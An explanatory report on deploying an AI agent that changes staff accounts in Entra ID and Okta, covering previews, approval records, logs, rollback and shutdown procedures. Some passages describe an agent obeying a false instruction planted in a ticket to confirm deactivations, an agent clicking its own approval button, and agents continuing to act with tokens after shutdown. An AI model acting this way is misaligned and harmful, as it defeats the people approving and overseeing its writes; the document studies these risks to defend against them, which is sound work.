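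### Previewing a change in the real tenant

Entra ID has several features that show part of a change in advance:

| Feature | What it shows | Does it change anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Report-only policy | How a sign-in policy would have treated real sign-ins | It creates the policy but does not enforce it |
| What If tool | Which policies apply to one simulated sign-in | No |
| Validation-only role request | Whether extra rules apply to activating a role | No |
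| PowerShell's `-WhatIf` option | Which changes a command would attempt | No |
| Provisioning one user on demand | What happens to one person in one application | Yes, for that person |

In report-only mode, Entra ID evaluates a policy at each sign-in and logs the result without enforcing it, according to Microsoft. To test a change to a live policy, an administrator can apply it to a report-only copy and compare the two. The log may show that a policy would have required a code from someone's phone, but not whether that person could have supplied one. It covers only sign-ins during the trial, so a week's results will miss an accountant who uses a system once a quarter. Report-only mode can also affect users, because a policy that requires a compliant device can repeatedly prompt people with Macs, iPhones and Android devices to choose a certificate.

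An administrator can use the What If tool without a real sign-in by choosing a user, an application and conditions such as location. The tool then lists the policies that would apply. Daniel won't be in the Finance Sign-in group until his department changes, so the administrator would learn more by simulating the sign-in of a colleague who is already there. A program can also run these simulations through Microsoft Graph, so the company could check a colleague for each of the month's 40 moves.

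A test with missing details can be wrongly reassuring. Microsoft gives the example of a policy for high-risk sign-ins to Office 365 from the United States. If the administrator supplies the user, application and location but not the risk level, the new version of the tool reports that the policy does not apply. The tool also ignores dependencies between services, so a test of Teams leaves out any policy on Exchange Online, which Teams relies on.

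According to Microsoft, the narrower role preview, `IsValidationOnly`, checks whether activating a role is subject to rules such as requiring a second factor. It does not predict what someone could do with the role. The option is off by default, so an agent that leaves it out submits a real request. A company that gives an agent this preview should make the tool set the option automatically instead of relying on the model to include it.

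PowerShell's `-WhatIf` option prints a description of what a command would do without doing it. Microsoft's *New-MgIdentityConditionalAccessPolicy* lists the option for the command that creates a sign-in policy, and many other commands have it. If a faulty search were about to move 500 people to Finance instead of twelve, the administrator would see 500 lines and could catch the error. But a command that stops before it contacts the directory cannot report which groups or licences would change.

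Provisioning a single user on demand is a small live test. It would show what the quoting tool does when Daniel loses access, but it would put his draft quotes at risk. The company should also check whether on-demand provisioning works for someone whose directory account is already disabled, since that is the case that matters when people leave.

Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, calls the tools for sign-in policies a "grab bag" and says none of them covers the whole process from design to troubleshooting. Other writes have even less support. Microsoft does not seem to offer a Graph preview for any of the staff-changes agent's four writes or for assigning a licence. If an agent with the necessary permission sends a request to change Daniel's department, Graph makes the change.

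The company can build a partial substitute by adding a trial mode to the MCP server, in which each write tool returns the request it would have sent. For a month, the agent would process all 65 real cases in this mode while the HR administrator made the changes herself, and someone would compare the agent's requests with her changes. This tests the agent's choices on real cases without putting anyone's access at risk. It doesn't test retries or downstream effects, because no write request is sent.

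### Microsoft's Conditional Access agent

Microsoft uses report-only mode to limit its Conditional Access Optimization Agent. Every 24 hours, the agent looks for users and applications that sign-in policies do not cover, and suggests new policies or changes to existing ones. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*, the agent cannot create any policy by default, even in report-only mode. An administrator can let it create report-only policies, but a person must approve each one before it takes effect. A Microsoft overview that appears to be older describes the opposite default, so administrators should check the setting in their own tenants.

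The agent's identity holds ten read permissions and one create permission, `Policy.Create.ConditionalAccessRO`, where "RO" probably stands for "report-only". None of the eleven names suggests a right to edit an existing policy, and Microsoft says the agent changes one only after an administrator approves the suggestion. A company can also connect the agent to ServiceNow, where the agent can make a change automatically once someone approves the change request. Before turning this on, the company should find out whose rights the agent uses to make the change.

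When an administrator approves a suggestion to add users to a policy, she also becomes an owner of the new group that holds them. Owners can usually change a group's members, so she may gain lasting influence over who the policy covers.

Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes how a new policy for all users can take effect in five phases. The agent proposes small, low-risk groups for the first phase and larger, higher-risk groups for later ones. An administrator can edit the groups and decides when each phase begins. The rollout pauses if the policy blocks more than 10 per cent of sign-ins during any phase.

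Some serious mistakes would not reach that threshold. At a company with 5,000 people who sign in equally often, a policy could lock out 450 of them and still stay below it. A policy with too many exceptions blocks hardly anyone, so it could pass all five phases while leaving accounts unprotected.

Microsoft has also run a controlled trial of the agent. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, recruited 162 identity administrators through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They assigned 79 of them at random to a group that could see the agent's suggestions, and the other 83 worked without it. Both groups used Entra ID with simulated data for a small organisation, and could search the web or use other AI tools. Each of the four tasks had a maximum score of 1:

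| Task | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find two similar policies and merge them | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Identify missing baseline policies | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan a phased rollout | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to existing policies | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| **Total out of 4** | **1.80** | **2.66** |

Administrators with the agent scored 48 per cent higher in total and took 43 per cent less time to reach the same accuracy, but they still missed about a third of the available marks. The effects are large and the study was randomised, although all three researchers work for the company that sells the agent.

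The marking was also lenient. For the last task, participants got full marks for choosing the right policy and at least half of the right users, even though in a real tenant the users they missed would not get the policy. Participants had only read access, so the trial measured how well people used the agent's advice and produced no evidence about writes. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether people relied on the agent too much, which is a serious question when one click turns a suggestion into a policy.

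### The first real accounts

In the third stage, the company's own applications respond to the agent's changes for the first time. The company could begin with ten volunteers who are actually changing departments. An administrative unit containing only those ten would prevent the agent from changing anyone else. If each move is like Daniel's, the team can check all ten writes and 110 downstream effects by hand.

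Volunteers from the IT department are convenient, but they often have unusual rights and may fix a problem without reporting it. The ten people should include someone from a department with many membership rules, someone who gets the same licence through two groups and, if the company uses Active Directory, someone whose account comes from there.

To test offboarding, the company can create a few dummy employees in the real tenant, give them accounts in the real applications and let the agent process their departures. This would show whether each application disables or deletes a leaver's account, without risking anyone's work. Before the agent handles real leavers, the company should confirm that it can restore whatever the applications delete.

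A test with ten people is too small to show what happens in a reorganisation. It would not reach a provisioning threshold of 100 removals or show how the agent behaves when Graph throttles its requests. It also gives little evidence of how often the agent fails.

### How many clean trials are enough?

The government agencies do not say how many successful tests should come before each increase in access. Statistics can show how much a given number proves. If an agent fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

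**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the staff-changes agent, with 65 tasks a month, the results are:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failed tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | All 65 a month |
| 20 | 13.9% | 9 a month |
| 65 | 4.5% | 3 a month |
| 300 | 1.0% | 8 a year |
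| 3,000 | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 a year |

An agent that fails 13.9 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. After 20 successes in 20 trials, 13.9 per cent is therefore the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. The true rate may be much lower.

The first row describes a read-only demonstration. It includes no writes, so it cannot rule out any write failure rate, however high. A month in trial mode tests the agent's choices 65 times, but it does not test what happens after the agent sends a request.

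The formula requires trials that are independent and representative. Moving the same test account between the same two departments 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300. Repetition is somewhat useful because an agent may act differently on identical prompts, but it won't reveal a problem with accounts from Active Directory. The team should draw its cases from past tickets, including badly written ones.

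The mix of tasks also matters. If 250 of the 300 trials are department moves, only 50 are departures, and the upper bound on the failure rate for departures alone is 5.8 per cent. At that rate, at least one of the 25 monthly departures would fail in most months.

With one failure in 20 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 13.9 to 21.6 per cent, or 14 tasks a month. If the team fixes the cause and no longer counts that failure, it has to restart the trial count from zero because the system has changed. The count also restarts when the supplier replaces the model, although the old test cases are still useful.

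Wider use can supply more trials. At 65 tasks a month, the company would reach 300 trials in less than five months if somebody compares the records before and after every task. If people check only after a complaint, they will count wrong access as a success whenever it suits the employee.

### Limits for rare errors

Even 300 clean trials provide little evidence about an error that happens once in 1,000 tasks. An agent with that fault would have a 74 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials and a 54 per cent chance of making the error at least once in a year of 780 tasks. That risk might be tolerable if the error delays one person's move, but not if it assigns 500 people to Finance.

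It would take about 2,300 error-free trials, or three years of staff changes, to show with 95 per cent confidence that an error occurs less than once a year. The model would probably change before then. The calculation also doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker looks for a message that works instead of sending a typical ticket.

A daily limit on changes reduces the damage from an error even if nobody knows how likely the error is. The agent handles about three people per working day, so the server could refuse to change more than ten in a day. The search that returned 500 people would then affect at most ten of them before someone had to intervene. HR could approve a higher limit for a single busy day. Placing the 50 administrators in a restricted unit also protects their accounts from errors that testing has not revealed.

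Limits on the number of changes also need tests, but these are much easier because ordinary code enforces the limit regardless of the model's output. If the limit is ten, the team can request eleven changes in the test tenant and check that the code rejects the eleventh. They can then repeat the test with several requests sent at once, and again after restarting the server.

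## Approving, recording and reversing writes

A limit of ten changes a day still allows ten wrong changes. The company therefore has to decide which writes should need a person's approval, and how to trace and undo wrong ones.

### Which writes need approval

The decision depends mainly on a write's reach, meaning how many people and systems it affects, and on how fully someone could undo it. For the staff-changes agent, the company could sort writes like this:

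| Write | Reach | Can someone undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a leaver's sessions | One person | No, but she can sign in again if someone re-enables her account | Automatic once a person has approved the departure |
| Remove a leaver from groups | One person, about ten groups | Yes, if someone saved the list of groups | Automatic once a person has approved the departure |
| Disable an account | One person and her connected applications | The account, yes; data in the applications, perhaps not | Approval |
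| Change a department | One person and about 11 downstream effects | Mostly | Approval |
| Delete an account or group | One person or a whole group | For a limited time, and not for every type of group | Refusal |
| Change a membership rule or sign-in policy | Possibly everyone | The setting, yes; its consequences, often not | Refusal |
| Assign a directory role | Everyone the role covers | The role, yes; what its holder did with it, often not | Refusal |

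Refusal means the agent has no tool for the operation, so an administrator has to do it herself. The server would also refuse any change to the 50 administrators' accounts.

The company should classify individual operations rather than whole tools, because one tool can combine several operations. Okta says its hosted MCP server has a tool called `manage_user` that can look up, create, update, deactivate and delete users. Allowing the whole tool would also allow deletion, while requiring approval for the whole tool would make people approve every lookup.

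Okta's *Best practices* advises administrators to treat writes as drafts for review and to test the agent on read-only questions before allowing bulk changes. Reviewing drafts suits staff changes well, but read-only questions test only part of what a write involves.

### Temporary elevation

An approved write needs a permission, but the agent doesn't need to hold that permission all day. With temporary elevation, it has a small standing permission and gets a larger one for a named task and a limited time. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity the same throughout and changing only what the identity may do. For an afternoon's departures, the steps could be:

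1. The agent starts the day with read access, and the HR administrator has no right to disable anyone.
2. At three o'clock, she requests the custom role over the leavers' unit and names the day's two departures.
3. A colleague approves the request, and the role becomes active for 30 minutes.
4. The agent disables the two accounts and ends their sessions.
5. The role expires at half past three, even if the agent has not finished.

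If she does this on 21 working days, the role is active for 10.5 hours a month, or about 1.4 per cent of the time. Someone who stole the agent's token at midnight could not use it to disable accounts. But during the 30 minutes, the agent could disable all 25 accounts in the unit, so the daily limit still matters.

With delegated access, if the HR administrator activates a broader role to solve another problem, the agent can use that role too, within its own scopes. She should therefore have a separate account for staff changes and activate other roles from a different account.

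The agent must not be able to activate or extend its own role. Its access must also expire automatically, since Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

### What an approval should record

Vuppala's article in Biometric Update follows an invented employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. When she confirms the request, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action. The permission works once and expires if unused. If the agent later asks for a different dashboard, Emily has to confirm again.

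A record for one departure could contain these details:

| Detail | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Staff-changes agent | Another agent using the approval |
| Affected account | Employee 3187, by her permanent identifier | A mix-up between two people called Priya |
| Permitted action | Disable the account, end its sessions and remove its group memberships | A password reset or deletion |
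| What the approver saw | The name, leaving date and list of groups | A later dispute about what she agreed to |
| Approver | HR administrator | An approval from someone without authority |
| Expiry | 18:00 on 30 October, or after one use | A retry next week |

The program that makes the change should read these details from the record and ignore the agent's own description of the approval. In Vuppala's design, it also checks that the facts are still true. If Emily has left the customer's account team since she asked, the request goes back for review.

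The agent must not be able to approve its own writes, because whatever made it request a wrong write could also make it approve one. For example, an agent that controls the HR administrator's browser might be able to click the approval button itself. For higher-risk requests, Vuppala recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a sign-in credential stored on a phone or security key).

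Since March 2026, Okta's open-source MCP server has required confirmation before operations such as deactivating a user, according to Okta (2026). The person sees a confirmation dialog if their application supports it. Otherwise, the server returns a message and leaves the language model to handle the confirmation, so a model following a false instruction in a ticket might confirm the operation without asking anyone. Before relying on this protection, a company should use an application that displays the dialog and check that the server accepts confirmation only through it.

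### People who approve without reading

A real approval is a weak safeguard if the approver doesn't read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for people paying less attention as they repeatedly click "approve". The best recent figures are also from Anthropic and cover Claude Code, its programming agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that people were careless.

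In a more direct experiment from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. An HR administrator who knows Priya would probably be more careful. But even if the administrator were four times as likely as the testers to notice a wrong request, she would still miss nearly half. If one in 100 of the agent's 780 yearly tasks produced a wrong request, there would be about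 eight a year, and at the testers' rate she would stop about one of them.

Asking for fewer approvals should help. Approving each of the agent's 340 monthly writes separately would mean about 16 prompts per working day. Grouping them by person would reduce this to 65 prompts a month, and a daily list would reduce it to 21 a month, with about three names on each. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans its agent presented but 3 per cent of individual requests. People seem to consider plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that they would notice a dangerous plan.

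The approver also needs to see the expected changes. For Daniel's move, the screen would show his old and new departments and the 11 downstream effects. Few people will read 12 lines carefully every day, so ordinary code should highlight anything that differs from earlier moves between the same departments. If the move would also add Daniel to Access Approvers, that line would appear at the top.

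Some checks work even when approvers don't read the requests. The daily limit of ten still applies, and code can compare each request with HR's records. Anthropic's automated, model-based check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so a second check is more useful if it relies on different information. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and these surely include changes to a company directory.

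People may turn approval prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A company deploying an agent should therefore enforce approval on the server that makes the writes, where the agent's user cannot change the setting.

The company can also measure how well approvals work. Once a month, the security team could add someone who isn't leaving to the list of departures, and set the server to reject that entry whatever the approver decides. If the approver accepts several of these false entries in a year, the company shouldn't count her approval as a safeguard.

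### What the logs show

When someone discovers a wrong write, the Graph activity log is a good place to start. According to Microsoft, it records every request that Graph received and processed for the tenant, including reads. The company has to turn it on and pay to store it. Microsoft estimates 60 to 75 gigabytes of logs a month for a company with 5,000 users.

Suppose an agent disables employee 3187's account. The entry depends heavily on whose authority the agent used:

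| Log field | Shared service account | Delegated access with a named agent |
|---|---|---|
| `AppId`, the program | An administration tool that several agents share | The staff-changes agent |
| `UserId`, the user | The service account | The HR administrator |
| `Scopes`, the delegated permissions in the token | `User.ReadWrite.All` | `User.EnableDisableAccount.All` and `User.Read.All` |
| `Wids`, the user's tenant-wide roles | Global Administrator | None, because her role covers only one unit |
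| `RequestMethod` and `RequestUri` | `PATCH /users/{id}` | `PATCH /users/{id}` |
| `ResponseStatusCode` | 204 | 204 |

The log contains identifiers, so an investigator has to look up the names. When programs share a service account, she learns only that one of them changed the user. Vuppala points out that such a change looks legitimate because an administrator's account made it, but nothing records who wanted or approved it. With delegated access, the investigator knows which agent to stop and whom to ask.

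Neither entry proves that the agent disabled the account. The log doesn't record the content of a request or the old and new values, so changing a user's department produces the same method and address as disabling their account. Entra ID's separate audit log records the change and the user or application that initiated it. An entry may include only one of them, so the company should make a test change and check whether the audit log records the agent as well as the HR administrator.

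Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* says that an agent's changes appear in the audit trail just as a human administrator's would, and presents this as an advantage. This helps an auditor list every change, but not determine whether the administrator or her agent made a particular one.

The Graph log also covers only part of a write's effects. For Daniel's move, it would show the agent's one request, while evidence of the 11 downstream effects would be in the audit log, the provisioning logs and the connected applications' records. None of these records includes the ticket or the sentence that led to the request.

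The company can connect the records itself. Graph logs a `ClientRequestId` if the program sends one, so the server could generate a unique identifier for each approved write, store it in the approval record and send it with the request. Microsoft also provides a query that matches the log's `SignInActivityId` with the token identifier in the sign-in logs. An investigator could then trace a change to its approval and sign-in. The agent should not be able to edit any of these records.

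Logs arrive too late to prevent much harm. Microsoft delivers most entries within 30 minutes, but some take up to two hours. An agent sending 100 writes a minute could move 500 people to Finance before the first entry arrived.

### Undoing changes in Entra ID

Entra ID has a recycle bin for deleted objects and a separate backup for changed ones. In most cases, the company also needs to know what the agent changed.

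| What went wrong | How to undo it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted an account | Restore it from the recycle bin | 30 days |
| The agent deleted a Microsoft 365 group or cloud security group | Restore it from the recycle bin | 30 days |
| The agent deleted a sign-in policy | Restore it from the recycle bin | 30 days |
| The agent changed a department or disabled an account | Write the old value back, or use the backup | 7 days for the backup |
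| The agent changed a sign-in policy | Use the backup | 7 days |
| The agent changed a group's membership rule | Write the old rule back from the company's own copy | As long as the company keeps the copy |
| The agent removed someone from a group | Add her back from a saved list | As long as the company keeps the list |
| Provisioning removed an account in a connected application | Use that application's own recovery feature | Depends on the application |

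A restored account keeps its identifier, group memberships, roles, licences and application assignments, according to Microsoft. The recycle bin does not cover every type of group, and the audit log does not show the type of a deleted group, so a "Delete group" entry may refer to a recoverable group or a permanently deleted one. Microsoft advises companies to keep a list of their groups and each group's type.

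Groups that come from Active Directory are a particular risk. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) warns companies changing their synchronisation tool that if they move objects out of its scope, administrators can restore the users but not the groups. An agent that can move groups between organisational units could therefore permanently delete a group without sending a delete request.

If the agent puts Daniel in the wrong department, the recycle bin doesn't help because his account hasn't been deleted. For such changes, Microsoft released Entra Backup and Recovery as a preview in March 2026 and later made it generally available. Petri's *Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery Helps Organizations Restore Critical Identity Data* reports that Microsoft increased the retention period from five to seven days. Microsoft plans a 30-day version for December, according to its *RM567885* (2026).

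Microsoft says the service makes one backup a day, which not even a Global Administrator can delete or change. An agent that misuses an administrator's rights therefore cannot destroy the backups. But it could permanently delete an account, which the service cannot recreate. This is a strong reason not to let agents permanently delete accounts.

Microsoft says the backup can restore properties including a user's department, job title, leaving date and whether the account is enabled, as well as every property of a sign-in policy. It can't restore a user's manager, a group's owners, changes to a membership rule, or changes to accounts that an organization manages in Active Directory.

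Whether the service can restore group memberships is less clear. Microsoft says the service's difference report, which compares a backup with the current tenant, includes changed memberships, but members are not in the list of group properties that the service can restore. The company should test restoring memberships before relying on it, and save a list of each leaver's groups before removing her from them.

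A daily backup can also be too old. If HR corrects Daniel's job title at ten and the agent changes his department at three, restoring his account from the previous night's backup could also undo the correction. Microsoft advises administrators to run a difference report before restoring anything. For a single account, saving the old value before each write is easier. The program that reverses the write should first check that the account still contains the value the agent wrote, in case someone has changed it since.

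The backup also covers agents, because the directory stores their identities and user accounts as ordinary objects, according to *Supported objects and recoverable properties in Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery* (2026). Restoring a program's record can bring back permissions attached to it, so after a large recovery the company should check that no agent has regained a permission that someone deliberately removed.

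### Undoing changes in Active Directory and Okta

Active Directory has a recycle bin too, but it is off by default and covers only deletions made after an administrator turns it on, according to Microsoft. A restored account gets back all its group memberships. Without the recycle bin, an administrator may still be able to revive a deleted account, but not its group memberships, according to Microsoft's *Recover objects from the AD recycle bin*. Microsoft's *Appendix A* gives a default recovery period of 180 days for deleted objects, but the page is old and was written for Windows Server 2008 R2, so a company should check its own setting. This recycle bin doesn't undo edits either, so someone has to know the old value to correct a wrong department.

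In Okta, the choice of operation largely determines how easy a mistake is to undo. Okta's *Deactivate and delete user accounts* compares three:

| Effect | Suspend | Deactivate | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the user's Okta sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removes application assignments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revokes administrator roles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removes group memberships | No | No | Yes |
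| Can an administrator reverse it? | Yes | Yes, but she may have to reassign some applications | No |

Okta also states that it has no restore point for the whole system. A company that uses Okta could have its agent suspend leavers and have a person deactivate them the next day. If the agent then suspended Priya by mistake, she would lose access for a few hours but keep her application assignments.

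### Restoring an account and restoring its effects

Even fully restoring the directory record may leave the person worse off. Suppose the agent moves the wrong Daniel to Finance and the quoting tool deletes his account. Correcting his department gets him a new account in the quoting tool, but his draft quotes are lost unless the tool keeps deleted data. The correction also can't undo the disclosure of anything he read in the accounting application in the meantime.

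Speed therefore matters most for changes that spread to connected applications. An administrator who notices the error within a few minutes may have time to pause provisioning before its next cycle deletes anything. She should then correct the department, wait for the groups to update, and check Daniel's memberships before restarting provisioning.

While a deleted cloud security group is in the recycle bin, everyone loses the access it gave them, according to Microsoft's *MC1183299*. Restoring the group brings back its members and settings, but an application may already have removed those members' accounts.

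A reversal is another write with downstream effects. To move 500 people back to Sales, a program would send 500 more requests, and it would give the wrong department to anyone who had since moved for a genuine reason. A person should approve such a reversal using a saved list of the agent's changes, and the program should process it in small groups.

### Stopping an agent

Undoing the agent's changes is pointless if it can make them again. Removing its permission does not necessarily end tokens already issued, so Microsoft recommends a shutdown procedure that invalidates both credentials and tokens. For the staff-changes agent, an administrator could do the following:

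1. Close the server that passes the agent's writes to Graph. This takes effect immediately if the agent has no Graph token of its own.
2. Disable the program in Entra ID and remove its credentials, so that it can't obtain new tokens.
3. End the HR administrator's sessions, so that the agent can't use a refresh token from her sign-in.
4. Remove the permissions, so that nobody restores them by turning the program back on.
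5. Search the Graph activity log for later requests from the same program.

In the last step, the log's `TokenIssuedAt` field shows whether a request used a token issued before or after the shutdown. If the administrator disabled the program at noon and a request at 12:20 used a token issued at 11:50, the shutdown did not end existing tokens. A token issued at 12:10 would mean that the program could still get new ones. Because entries can take two hours to arrive, she should repeat the search later in the day.

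Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling agents and reversing their changes. In a test tenant, a team can start the agent on a long list of department changes and shut it down halfway through. The time between the shutdown and the last successful request shows how long a faulty agent could keep making changes after being shut down. At 100 writes a minute, a ten-minute delay would allow another 1,000 changes.
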